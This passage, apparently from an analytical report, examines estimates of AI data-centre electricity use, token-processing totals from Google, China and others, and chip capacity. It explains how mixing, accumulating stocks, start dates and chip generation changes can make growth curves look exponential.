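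Lawrence Berkeley's and the IEA's estimates agree less closely for 2023, at 176 and 154 terawatt-hours. The two models share a method, but their results differ by 14%, nearly as much as a year's growth. Estimates of world totals have varied more. Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* lists one estimate of 350–500 terawatt-hours for 2021 and another of 240–340 for 2022.

Multiplying the energy of a chatbot query by the number of queries gives a far smaller total. Google reports 0.24 watt-hours for its median text prompt. Even at 1 watt-hour each, 10 billion queries a day would use 3.65 terawatt-hours a year, about 2% of what AI-focused sites used in 2025. Ritchie suspects that much of the rest goes to AI inside other services, such as search summaries, social media feeds and advertising, though companies do not publish the breakdown needed to confirm this. Agents may also account for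 some of it. Spencer and Singh estimate that an agent using a reasoning model consumes about 50 watt-hours per task in the chips alone.

### How the projections changed

The IEA's central projection for 2030 did not change between its 2025 and 2026 reports. *Energy demand from AI*, part of the 2025 report, gives 945 terawatt-hours. The "about 950" in the 2026 headlines is a rounding of the 945 in the data tables. *The IEA Weighs in*, a commentary by a peer reviewer of the 2025 report, describes the 2026 figure as a marginal increase.

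IIR's *AI set to drive doubling of electricity demand from data centres* relays the 2025 projection that electricity use at AI-focused data centres would more than quadruple by 2030. In 2026, the IEA projected that it would triple, to about 465 terawatt-hours. The multiple is lower only because the starting year changed. The projected total is three times the 2025 figure of 155 terawatt-hours and 4.5 times the 2024 figure of 103.

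The main revisions are in the alternative cases. In the 2025 report, electricity use roughly tripled by 2030 in the "Lift-Off" case of faster AI adoption, which would be about 1,250 terawatt-hours. The new figure is 1,008, because Spencer and Singh expect shortages of equipment and grid connections to limit construction even in this case. In the "Headwinds" case of slower adoption, the 2025 report had use levelling off at around 700 terawatt-hours in 2035, and the new data tables give 942. Spencer and Singh nevertheless call this case largely unchanged and still use 700 elsewhere in the report as the bottom of the range for 2035, so a quoted IEA low case could be either figure.

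The central projection also assumes that growth slows sharply. Tripling in five years means growing about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. In the model, annual shipments of AI chips rise only 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, or 17% a year. Epoch AI estimates that 2.7 times as much computing power was installed in 2025 as in 2024. The shipment figure counts chips and Epoch's measures computing power, but better chips could not account for most of a difference that large.

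Spencer and Singh take the shipment figures from industry forecasts and point to physical limits on growth. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. Transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines about five. These limits are good reasons to expect slower growth, but citing the 2030 figure as evidence that the boom is about to slow would be circular, because the slowdown is an input to the projection.

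### Checking capacity against use

Epoch AI's figure of 30 gigawatts is the power all the chips would need if they ran at full load at once. Reports often present it as actual use. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026), which covers a Stanford report, describes AI data centres as "using about 29.6 gigawatts" by late 2025. A constant draw of 30 gigawatts would come to 263 terawatt-hours a year, 70% more than the IEA's figure of 155 for AI-focused sites.

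The 155 terawatt-hours covers all of 2025, while the 30 gigawatts describes the end of the year, when there were many more chips than in January. Dividing 155 by 263 gives a plausible-looking average draw of 59% of the maximum, but a fair comparison needs the average capacity during 2025, which requires estimating how fast capacity grew.

Capacity in gigawatts grew more slowly than computing power, and several estimates of the improvement in computing per watt roughly agree:

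- Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply a gain of about 33% a year.
- Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power capacity every ten, which implies a gain of about 43% a year.
- Spencer and Singh put the improvement in leading AI chips at 30–40% a year over the past decade.

If the stock of computing tripled in 2025 and computing per watt improved by about 35%, power capacity grew roughly 2.2-fold. The IEA found a similar rate using satellite images of 21 very large AI sites in the United States, where capacity tripled in 18 months, or slightly more than doubled each year.

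On that basis, capacity grew from about 14 gigawatts at the start of the year to 30 at the end, and averaged about 21. If chips started work one quarter after their sale, the average running capacity was only about 17 gigawatts, which would use 150 terawatt-hours in a year at constant full load. The IEA's figure is higher, even though chips do not run at full load all year. An overhead smaller than 2.5 would widen the gap. AI-focused sites must therefore contain a good deal of equipment that Epoch AI does not count, unless chips start work much sooner than Epoch AI supposes or one of the two estimates is wrong.

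### Why computing tripled and electricity rose by half

The stock of computing also grew faster than the electricity use of AI-focused sites in 2025, threefold against 1.5-fold, which leaves a factor of two to explain. The causes of this gap combine by multiplication, so the table gives each one's share as ln f ÷ ln 2, where f is the factor it contributes.

| Possible cause | Factor | Share of the gap |
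|---|---|---|
| More computing per watt | 1.3 to 1.43 | 38–52% |
| Lower average draw and PUE | 1.04 | 6% |
| Deployment lag three months longer than a year before | 1.2 | about 28% |

Efficiency is the best supported of these and explains between two-fifths and half of the gap. The small second factor comes from the IEA's averages for all data centres, in which power draw fell from 49% to 48% of capacity and PUE improved from 1.41 to 1.38. Utilisation at AI sites could have fallen further without appearing in these averages, but to close the rest of the gap it would have had to fall by about a third in one year, for instance from 60% to 41%. That would be hard to reconcile with the shortage of computing that AI companies describe.

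A constant deployment lag would widen the gap. Epoch AI's sales figures suggest that the stock grew even faster in 2024 than in 2025, and a constant lag would carry some of that faster growth into 2025. Only a lengthening lag would narrow the gap, but CoreWeave's statements about installation times suggest that the lag was getting shorter. Without a lengthening lag, around half of the gap remains.

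Different boundaries could explain much of the remaining discrepancy. Suppose that 60 of the 103 terawatt-hours that AI-focused sites used in 2024 went to ordinary servers, storage and older chips, and that this part did not grow. The other 43 terawatt-hours would have grown 2.2-fold to 95, in line with the growth in power capacity, and the total would have reached 155. This split would also resolve the mismatch in levels, because 95 terawatt-hours is 63% of what 17 gigawatts would use at full load. The 43 terawatt-hours would be about 10% of all data-centre electricity in 2024, in the middle of the 5–15% range that Carbon Brief cites for AI.

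The 60 terawatt-hours was chosen only to make the other numbers fit. It would mean that more than half of the electricity at AI-focused sites in 2024 did not go to recent AI chips, which seems high for sites that the IEA identifies by their AI servers. The boundary probably explains part of the remainder, and errors in one or both estimates probably explain the rest. The IEA's model does not appear to miss a large amount of new hardware. Its figure for the capacity of all data centres grew by 17 gigawatts in 2025, and the AI chips sold that year would have needed about 16 gigawatts by Epoch AI's method.

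Anyone who judges the boom by the 17% rise in data centres' electricity will therefore miss most of the build-out.

### Requests for grid connections

Requests to connect data centres to the grid have grown faster than computing or electricity use, and they are a poor measure of both. Connections can take five to ten years in many places, so a developer who needs one site has good reason to apply for several and build wherever power is available first. A 500-megawatt project with three applications adds 1.5 gigawatts to the total requested. If the applications go to different grid operators, the duplication isn't visible in any single queue. Other applicants are speculators who have not yet secured the money, the chips or a customer.

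Texas is the best-documented case. By December 2024, large electricity users had asked its grid operator, ERCOT, for connections totalling about 63 gigawatts, roughly three-quarters of it for data centres. Requests totalled 130 gigawatts four months later and more than 230 by January 2026. The highest demand recorded on the Texas grid is 85 gigawatts. Over roughly the same period, US data centres' electricity use rose by 22%, from 183 to 224 terawatt-hours.

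Spencer and Singh also cite 160 gigawatts of data centres in the Texas queue alone, more than the 114 gigawatts installed in all the world's data centres. At a typical American PUE of 1.3, about 123 of the 160 gigawatts would power computing equipment. If all of it were for AI, the servers would use nearly five years of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory at the current limit. Developers cannot build most of these projects soon.

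Similar queues have formed elsewhere. In Alberta, data centres requested 16 gigawatts, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator imposed a temporary cap of 1.2 gigawatts. According to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, 140 proposed schemes in Britain could need 50 gigawatts, which is 5 gigawatts above the national peak.

Analysts cannot turn such queues into a forecast by applying a fixed discount, because the share of projects that developers complete varies and is unknown in advance. EPRI's range for the electricity use of American data centres in 2030 is 383 to 793 terawatt-hours, depending on assumptions about project completion. Many grid operators now also ask for larger deposits and proof that a project is ready before it can join a queue, so a queue could shrink sharply while construction continues at the same pace.

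## How totals of tokens are compiled

A company that runs an AI model can count the tokens it processes exactly, because its own servers handle every request. But companies have no common definition of what to count, and they seldom explain whether their totals include the text a model reads, the text it writes, or both. Google has published one of the few series long enough to follow, with five totals over two years.

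### Google's monthly total

Google (2025) put its monthly total at 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024 and more than 480 trillion in May 2025. In October 2025 its chief executive, Pichai (2025), gave a new figure of over 1.3 quadrillion and repeated the 980 trillion that Google had announced in July. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total* gives the 980 trillion as the total for June. Pichai (2026) told developers in *I/O 2026* that the monthly total had passed 3.2 quadrillion by May 2026.

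If two totals N₁ and N₂ are m months apart, the yearly growth factor between them is (N₂ ÷ N₁)^(12/m). The table gives this factor for each interval and for three longer spans.

| From | To | Growth over the interval | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | May 2025 | 49-fold | 49 |
| May 2025 | June 2025 | 2.04-fold | about 5,200 |
| June 2025 | October 2025 | 1.33-fold | 2.3 |
| October 2025 | May 2026 | 2.46-fold | 4.7 |
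| May 2025 | May 2026 | 6.7-fold | 6.7 |
| June 2025 | May 2026 | 3.3-fold | 3.6 |
| May 2024 | May 2026 | 330-fold | 18 |

Moving the starting date from May to June 2025 cuts the yearly growth factor from 6.7 to 3.6, because the total doubled in between. Growth in that month alone is equivalent to a yearly factor of 5,200, which is useless as a forecast. It is also unreliable as a description, since it would drop to 72 if the two figures were really two months apart, as the announcements were.

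In October 2025 the venture capitalist Tunguz (2025) asked whether growth in Google's token total was slowing, because the total had risen by about 250 trillion a month between the May and July announcements but by only 107 trillion a month since then. Over the next seven months it rose by about 270 trillion a month, though percentage growth was still far slower than in the first year.

The most recent figures cover only part of the total. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) gave no new overall number, only the traffic through Google's APIs, which let customers' own software use its models. That traffic was about 22 billion tokens a minute in July 2026. By October it was nearly 32 billion, a 4.6-fold increase from 7 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The October rate amounts to about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month,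 more than the whole company's total in October 2025. Growth measured from an earlier date is again very different. Tunguz calculated that API traffic had grown 52-fold over 2025, from about 8.3 trillion tokens a month.

API traffic made up about a quarter of Google's token total in both October 2025 and May 2026. Most of its tokens therefore come from its own products, where Google decides how often a model runs.

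Companies sometimes announce cumulative counts instead, which can only rise. Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, and by December 4 it had processed 100 trillion tokens for API customers, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). That averages about 4.3 billion tokens a minute over 16 days, or roughly 14% of the API traffic Google reported in October.

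### What can raise the count

Pichai calls tokens a "great proxy" for the scale of adoption. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that tokens mostly measure computing effort, and that the rise in 2025 probably came mainly from a switch to reasoning models. These models write out long intermediate steps, usually hidden from the user, before they answer. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor in tests by Artificial Analysis.

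A small switch of this kind could explain the jump of June 2025. If the number of requests did not change and a share s of the old traffic moved to a model that uses 17 times as many tokens, the total would grow by a factor of (1 − s) + 17s, which equals 2.04 when s is 6.5%. Google has not published the breakdown that would show whether this happened. Reasoning often produces a better answer, so the extra tokens are not necessarily wasted, but they make the token count a poor measure of how many people use AI or how often.

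Agents raise the count in a different way, because at each step the model usually processes the whole record of the task so far. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and adds 1,000 at every step from its own output and tool results. At step k the model processes 5,000 + 1,000 × (k − 1) tokens. Over 40 steps that adds up to 980,000 tokens, although the finished record is only 45,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of steps to 80 raises the total to 3.56 million, about 3.6 times as many.

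Providers avoid most of this repeated work by caching, or storing the results for text the model has already processed. A cached token takes much less computation to process than a new one, and customers usually pay less for it. In the 40-step example, the total would be about 22 times as high with cached tokens as without them. Google does not specify in its announcements whether its totals include cached tokens.

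Automatic features add tokens that users did not request. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google automatically places above search results, had 2.5 billion monthly users by May 2026. Creative Strategies' *Google I/O 2025* (2025) lists Search, the Gemini app and cloud APIs among the sources of the 480 trillion tokens, so tokens from a new AI feature in any of them presumably count toward the total. AI Mode, a conversational form of search, reached a billion monthly users about a year after launch. The AI tools used by Google's own programmers went from half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to more than three trillion in May. The May figure would be about 3% of the company's total if Google includes these tokens.

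Google's total probably includes images and video too, though Google gives no separate figures for them. Images are unlikely to account for much of it, but video could add more. People had made more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana models by May 2026. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, those images would come to about 50 trillion tokens, less than 2% of one month's total.

The token count can also rise much faster than the resources used to serve the tokens. In *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that Google had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% over 2025. If the unit is a token, and if costs fell as much in the year to May 2026, serving 6.7 times as many tokens cost Google about 1.5 times as much.

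### Other companies and OpenRouter

Other companies' figures usually cover fewer products than Google's. In April 2025 Microsoft announced that Foundry, its service for developers, had processed more than 100 trillion tokens in a quarter, half of them in the last month (Tunguz, 2025, *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*). Google's 480 trillion a month is almost ten times Microsoft's 50 trillion, but it includes Search. Google's API traffic was only about 8.3 trillion tokens in December 2024, so Microsoft may well have been ahead on comparable products.

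OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, counts tokens the same way for every model. Exponential View (2025), a technology newsletter, describes a study of 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, which has more than 300 models and five million developers. The study is valuable for details that model companies keep private, such as the size of a typical request, which was about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. It is much less useful for totals, because Google alone processed about 105 trillion tokens a day by May 2026, more than the whole study covered.

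OpenRouter's users are also unrepresentative. Yang, in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, cites OpenRouter data to show that Chinese models overtook American ones in weekly tokens in early March 2026. But the data exclude people who use ChatGPT or Gemini through their makers' own apps, so the ranking applies only to developers who use OpenRouter.

### China's official figures

China's National Data Administration publishes national totals for daily token use. TechNode (2025) reports its figures for early 2024 and June 2025, and Fujian government (2026) reports those for the start and end of 2025. Zhu gives the March 2026 figure in *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*.

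| Date | Tokens a day | Yearly factor since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 100 billion | – |
| Start of 2025 | just over 1 trillion | 10 |
| End of June 2025 | over 30 trillion | about 900 |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | 11 |
| March 2026 | over 140 trillion | about 4 |

Growth was fastest in the first half of 2025, when Google's total also rose quickly, doubling between May and June. Officials tend to quote the rise over the whole period, more than a thousandfold in about two years, which hides the slower growth since mid-2025. TechNode (2026) reports that an official was still citing the March figure in July 2026, and links the rise to agents that call a model several times for a single instruction.

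The official figures are hard to reconcile. A government survey counted about 21,100 trillion tokens for 2025, according to GMT Eight's *Explosive Token Growth Signals New Stage for China’s AI* (2026). That is an average of 58 trillion a day. Steady growth between the daily figures in the table would give a yearly total of only about 12,000 trillion. Even if use had been 30 trillion a day throughout the first half, it would have needed to average 86 trillion in the second, which does not fit well with a gradual rise to 100 trillion. The survey may cover more services than the daily count does, or one of the figures may be wrong.

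### Estimates for the whole world

Worldwide totals have to include estimates for companies that publish no token counts. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 13 quadrillion a month. The investment research firm I/O Fund cites a figure of 11 quadrillion a month and contrasts it with the 5.6 quadrillion that Goldman Sachs published in May 2026.

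The Google and Chinese figures provide a rough check on the global estimates. China's 140 trillion tokens a day is about 4.3 quadrillion a month, and Google's total was 3.2 quadrillion. The two should overlap little, because Google does not offer Gemini in mainland China. Their sum, 7.5 quadrillion, is a third more than Goldman Sachs's figure for the world. Goldman must have used a narrower definition, unless its estimate is too low or the Chinese count is inflated. Exponential View's estimate leaves nearly 6 quadrillion a month for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and everyone else, which is plausible but hard to verify.

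### How many tokens the chips could produce

Epoch AI instead estimates how many tokens the existing chips could produce. It assumes that all the 72-chip racks of GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, run a single model, Kimi K2.6. This Chinese model has a trillion internal numbers, or weights, which anyone can download. They take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each.

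A model processes a request in two stages. During prefill, it reads the whole input at once and stores intermediate results for every token. During decoding, it writes the output one token at a time. Each stage requires both arithmetic and moving data from memory, and whichever is slower limits the stage's speed.

Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill. When B users each send 8,000 tokens, a GB200 rack needs about B milliseconds to do the calculations. Reading the weights from memory takes less than one millisecond, and the rack does it only once for all the users.

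Decoding speed depends on how fast the rack can read its memory, because for every new token it must read all 500 gigabytes of weights again, along with the stored results for each user's text. At 576 terabytes a second, reading the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds per token, or about 869 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens. Over those 1,000 tokens, reading the stored results adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user, and the arithmetic takes about the same.

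Operators can run the two stages at the same time, so that the arithmetic for one group of users fills the time that another group spends waiting for memory. The time to serve B users is then

t = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds,

where the first term is all the arithmetic and the second is all the movement of data. Since each user receives 1,000 tokens, the rack produces 1,000 × B ÷ t tokens per millisecond, with t in milliseconds.

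With 100 users, t is 919 microseconds, and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second. Most of that time is spent reading the weights, and the same reading could serve more users. With 869 users, the reading and arithmetic terms are equal, and output reaches about 667,000 tokens a second. Beyond that point arithmetic is the limit, so adding users makes everyone wait longer without raising output. Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together, lets the rack reach its limit with fewer users.

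Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 test runs of a closely related model and found that the uncorrected version overestimated output fivefold on average, though by less at high loads. The formula fit best when it assumed that the chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections lower the estimate for a GB200 rack to about 400,000 tokens a second for 8,000-token requests. The largest tests used far fewer chips than a full rack, so this figure is partly an extrapolation.

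Adding up all the racks gives the following totals. The last column adds the input tokens that the model would read.

| Input and output per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

Output falls fortyfold from the first row to the last, although the hardware and the model are the same. The longest requests contain 16 times as much input as the shortest for the same output. The work of relating each token to the ones before it also grows with the square of the length, so it becomes 256 times as large. Counting input tokens too, as Google probably does in its total, reduces the difference from fortyfold to less than threefold.

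The number of tokens that chips can produce also depends on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Kimi sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 is nearly four times as expensive to run, and the same chips could produce only about a quarter as many tokens with it.

### Setting supply beside demand

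Epoch AI bases its estimate of demand, 0.2 to 4 billion output tokens a second, on token use by software engineers. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day if there are 25 input tokens for every output token. Some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy 25 million output tokens at Kimi K2.6's prices. Epoch AI multiplies these two daily rates by about 14 million people to get the low and high ends of its range. That is 47% of the world's 30 million software engineers, the share who would be using AI daily if a 2025 survey is representative.

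The top of this range is hard to believe as an estimate of present demand. If 14 million people each spent $300 every working day, they would spend more than $1 trillion a year, and $300 is a ceiling for some staff at one very rich company. The bottom of the range is more realistic, although it counts only software engineers. At the same ratio of 25 to 1, the chips could produce 6 billion output tokens a second, so demand within this range would use 3% to 67% of their capacity.

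Exponential View's worldwide estimate, equal to about 5 billion tokens a second, suggests even more spare capacity. Epoch AI compares it with the chips' output alone. If the estimate includes input, as Google's count very likely does, the right comparison is with the last column of the table, and worldwide use is only 3–8% of capacity.

Yet Pichai described Google as "supply constrained" in July 2026, and Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours. The supply model probably overstates available capacity because it assumes that every chip sold is already running, does only inference, and serves one well-tuned model at a steady load all day. Companies also need chips for training and research, demand has peaks, and the best models can be much larger than Kimi K2.6. A company can therefore run short of capacity for its largest models at busy hours while the world total seems ample.

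Epoch AI's case for an approaching shortage depends more on growth. It estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. But the tenfold figure comes from the tokens that Google and other providers served, and they can serve only as many as they have the capacity to produce. With smaller models, caching and better software, they can increase that number much faster than they add chips. The 3.4-fold figure excludes these gains because it is calculated for a fixed model and request length. Google's 78% cut in unit costs alone would let it serve 4.5 times as many tokens on the same budget, though some of that saving may come from newer chips.

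Tenfold annual growth is also high for Google, whose token total grew 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026. The assumed growth rate greatly affects when a shortage would arrive. If demand took up a tenth of capacity today and supply grew 3.4-fold a year, demand growing tenfold a year would exhaust capacity in about two years. If demand instead grew 4.6-fold a year, as Google's API traffic did, that would take between seven and eight years.

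## Why a total can look exponential for a few years

A growth rate such as tenfold or 4.6-fold a year describes a total, and its value depends partly on how analysts compile that total. Several ordinary features of totals produce steep or steepening curves whether AI is nearing a threshold or companies are simply spending heavily, so it helps to recognise these features before interpreting a curve.

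### Parts that grow at different rates

When the parts of a total grow at constant but different rates, the total's growth rate rises, because the fastest-growing part makes up more and more of the total. Here is an invented example in which 90 units of the total grow 1.3-fold a year and the other 10 grow fourfold.

| Year | Slow part | Fast part | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
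| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 117 | 40 | 157 | 1.57-fold |
| 2 | 152 | 160 | 312 | 1.99-fold |
| 3 | 198 | 640 | 838 | 2.68-fold |
| 4 | 257 | 2,560 | 2,817 | 3.36-fold |
| 5 | 334 | 10,240 | 10,574 | 3.75-fold |

Each part grows at its own constant percentage rate, so it would be a straight line on a logarithmic chart, while the total would bend upwards. The bend is temporary, because the total can never grow faster than its fastest-growing part.

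The general rule comes from demography, where *Introduction to Demographic Heterogeneity* credits it to Keyfitz. Let part i have size Kᵢ and a constant growth rate rᵢ, so that Kᵢ(t) = Kᵢ(0) × e^(rᵢt). If sᵢ is its share of the total, the growth rate of the total is the weighted average

r̄ = Σ sᵢrᵢ.

A part gains share when it outgrows the total and loses share when it lags, so sᵢ changes at the rate sᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). The growth rate of the total therefore changes at the rate

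dr̄/dt = Σ rᵢsᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) = Σ sᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)².

The last step works because the terms sᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) add up to zero, so subtracting r̄ from the first rᵢ doesn't change the sum. The result is the share-weighted variance of the parts' growth rates, which is positive unless all the parts grow at the same rate.

*Introduction to Demographic Heterogeneity* applies the rule to the United States and Mexico, starting in 1970. The United States has 200 million people and grows 0.75% a year, while Mexico has 50 million and grows 3.5%. Their combined growth rate rises from 1.3% to 2.1% over fifty years. Holding it at 1.3% would give a final population of 479 million, but projecting each country separately gives 579 million. Vaupel and Yashin note that almost all the distinctive features of mixed populations appear with just two large subgroups.

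A total with very many parts, each growing exponentially at its own rate, can even imitate hyperbolic growth. Suppose the parts' starting shares fall exponentially as their growth rates rise, and the average rate at the start is 1/T. The total after t years is then T/(T − t) times its starting size. If T is five years, the total reaches 1.25, 1.67, 2.5 and 5 times its starting size after one, two, three and four years, and becomes infinite at five. This can happen only if the parts' growth rates have no upper limit. Real totals have a fastest part, so their growth rate eventually levels off. But for a few years a real total could still look hyperbolic, so a hyperbolic curve does not by itself show that AI is speeding up its own development.

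Mixing can also hide a slowdown in the parts. If the parts' growth rates change, the formula gains a second term, the share-weighted average of those changes. Suppose that after year 1 in the table, the slow part's growth fell from 1.3-fold to 1.2-fold and the fast part's from fourfold to 2.65-fold. The total would again grow 1.57-fold, and its line on a logarithmic chart would stay straight.

Data centres' electricity use is probably an example of mixing. The IEA's figures imply that in 2025 it grew by 50% at AI-focused sites and by about 5% at all other data centres, raising the total by 17%. If both groups kept growing at those rates, the total would rise by about a fifth in 2026 and by nearly a quarter in 2027. Someone who saw only the total might well report that demand was accelerating.

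Differences in growth rate between owners seem to do very little to speed up the growth of total computing capacity. The five largest hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud data centres, raised their share of the world's AI computing from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. This means the yearly growth factor of their stock was about 1.23 times everyone else's. In a total that triples each year, that gap would raise yearly growth only from 3-fold to about 3.03-fold.

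An analyst can detect mixing by splitting the total and plotting each part on a logarithmic chart. If the parts are straight and only the total bends, the acceleration comes from the changing mix. *Heterogeneity and the implied dynamics of regional growth rates* develops methods for measuring this effect, to examine whether an apparent turnaround in population growth outside American cities was an artefact of aggregation. A part that is itself a mixture has to be split further. AI-focused data centres, for example, contain ordinary servers as well as AI chips.

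The growth is real even if mixing explains the acceleration. In the table, the fast part grows a thousandfold in five years, and someone interested in a capability threshold may care only about that part. But it grew just as fast in year 1, when it was easy to overlook, so nothing new happened when the total began to accelerate.

### Stocks that accumulate past purchases

A total can grow quickly for years after the yearly additions to it have levelled off. In this invented example, a company owns 5 units, 1 of which it added in the latest year. It then buys 6 units every year.

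| Year | Additions | Stock at end of year | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1.25-fold |
| 1 | 6 | 11 | 2.2-fold |
| 2 | 6 | 17 | 1.55-fold |
| 3 | 6 | 23 | 1.35-fold |

Although purchases rose only once, in year 1, the stock more than quadrupled in three years, growing an average of 1.66-fold a year. The stock's growth factor each year is 1 + A/S, where A is the year's additions and S is the stock at the start of the year. A jump in A raises the factor at once, and the factor then falls slowly as S grows.

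The world's stock of AI chips still reflects earlier growth. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while additions to it were 2.7 times those of 2024. If both figures are right, the stock grew about 3.9-fold in 2024, so its growth slowed in 2025. If additions kept growing 2.7-fold a year, the stock's growth would gradually approach that rate too.

The same figures show how poor a warning the stock would give of a slump. It stood at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, two-thirds of it added during that year. These are the possible results for the end of 2026, if owners retire no chips:

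| Additions in 2026 | Stock at end of 2026 | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times those of 2025 | 56 million | 2.8-fold |
| Same as 2025 | 33 million | 1.67-fold |
| Half those of 2025 | 27 million | 1.33-fold |

Chip sales could halve, which would be a disaster for the companies that make them, and the stock would still grow by a third.

Plotting additions instead of the stock makes the problem visible. In the first example, additions step up once and then stay flat. Additions are noisier than the stock, though, so a change over one or two quarters may mean little.

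Starting the count late causes a related error. Suppose a company has bought 10 chips a year for decades, and an analyst begins counting today. The analyst's total will be 10 after one year, 20 after two and 30 after three. It doubles in the second year and grows by half in the third, even though the company buys the same number each year. Epoch AI's comparison of hyperscalers begins in 2024 partly because totals built on less than a year of earlier purchases were unstable.

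### A jump near the start of the series

A single jump can raise the growth rate that analysts calculate for a whole series. Take a quantity that doubles every year but also makes a one-off fourfold jump in its first year, so that its values are 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Analysts usually fit a straight line to the logarithms of such values. Here, the least-squares line implies growth of 2.64-fold a year, although the quantity grew eightfold in the first year and only doubled in each year after that.

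The jump has this much effect partly because the series is short. With ten yearly values instead of five, the same jump would raise the fitted growth only to 2.16-fold. The simplest check is to move the start date. Dropping the first value lowers the fitted growth to exactly twofold.

Nvidia's sales make a good test because they were nearly flat through 2022 and then surged in 2023. The table uses Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates of the computing power Nvidia sold each quarter. It compares several starting quarters with the same final quarter, Q3 2025, when sales reached 2.37 million H100-equivalents.

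| Starting quarter | Sales in that quarter (H100-equivalents) | Yearly factor to the third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2022 | 71,000 | 2.9 |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | 77,000 | 3.5 |
| First quarter of 2023 | 92,000 | 3.7 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 571,000 | 2.6 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1,699,000 | 2.0 |

The growth rate is highest when the period measured starts just before the surge. Moving the start by one year, from early 2023 to early 2024, lowers the rate from 3.7-fold to 2.6-fold a year. Projecting both rates three years ahead gives totals that differ nearly threefold.

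Epoch AI's own estimates for all chip companies differ in the same direction. In January 2026 it reported that quarterly sales had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and in October it reported 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The October estimate also includes newer data, so the later start date may not explain the whole difference.

Starting a trend line later can overstate growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* begins its trend lines in 2019, when Summit, at an American government laboratory, had the most chips of the leading systems, with 27,648. By March 2025 xAI's Colossus had 200,000, which is growth of about 38% a year. But Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine from 2013, had 48,000 chips, and growth from then to Colossus was only about 13% a year. The paper acknowledges that including systems from before 2019 would probably lower its estimate of growth in chip numbers.

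There is still a reasonable case for starting in 2019. By then, Tianhe-2 did not rank among the ten leading AI systems by performance, and the large machines of that period mainly served scientific research. Companies have since built most of the largest systems to train and run commercial AI. Because 2019 marks this change as well as the start of the data, it is easier to defend than a date that marks only where the data begin.

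The end of a series also needs care. In the January table, Nvidia's entries for the last quarter of 2025 add up to 722,000 H100-equivalents, 70% less than the quarter before, because the entries stop on October 26. Nvidia had not yet reported its next fiscal quarter. For its estimates of AI chips' power capacity, Epoch AI filled this gap by assuming that Nvidia's, Google's and AMD's sales had kept growing at their average rate since early 2024. That is a sensible way to estimate the level, but the final point then cannot show whether growth was speeding up or slowing down.

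### New generations of chips

The yearly factor of 2.0 in the last row of the table has a different cause. Early 2025 was in the middle of a change between chip generations. When a faster chip replaces an older one, the computing power sold each quarter rises quickly and then levels off. Suppose a company sells 100 chips every quarter and introduces a new model that is 2.5 times as fast. If the new model's share of sales goes from zero to 30%, 70% and then 100%, the computing power sold rises from 100 to 145, 205 and 250, and stays at 250 until the next generation arrives.

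Growth over those three quarters is equivalent to 3.4-fold a year, and then it stops. If a new generation arrives every two years, the long-run rate is only about 1.6-fold a year, so a rate measured only during the ramp or only during the lull would be far from it.

Nvidia went through such a change when it moved from its Hopper chips to Blackwell. The next table again uses the January estimates.

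| Quarter | Computing power sold (H100-equivalents) | Growth since the previous quarter | Growth since a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 0.83 million | 1.22-fold | 2.43-fold |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.24 million | 1.49-fold | 2.75-fold |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1.70 million | 1.37-fold | 2.97-fold |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.90 million | 1.12-fold | 2.78-fold |
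| Third quarter of 2025 | 2.37 million | 1.25-fold | 2.85-fold |

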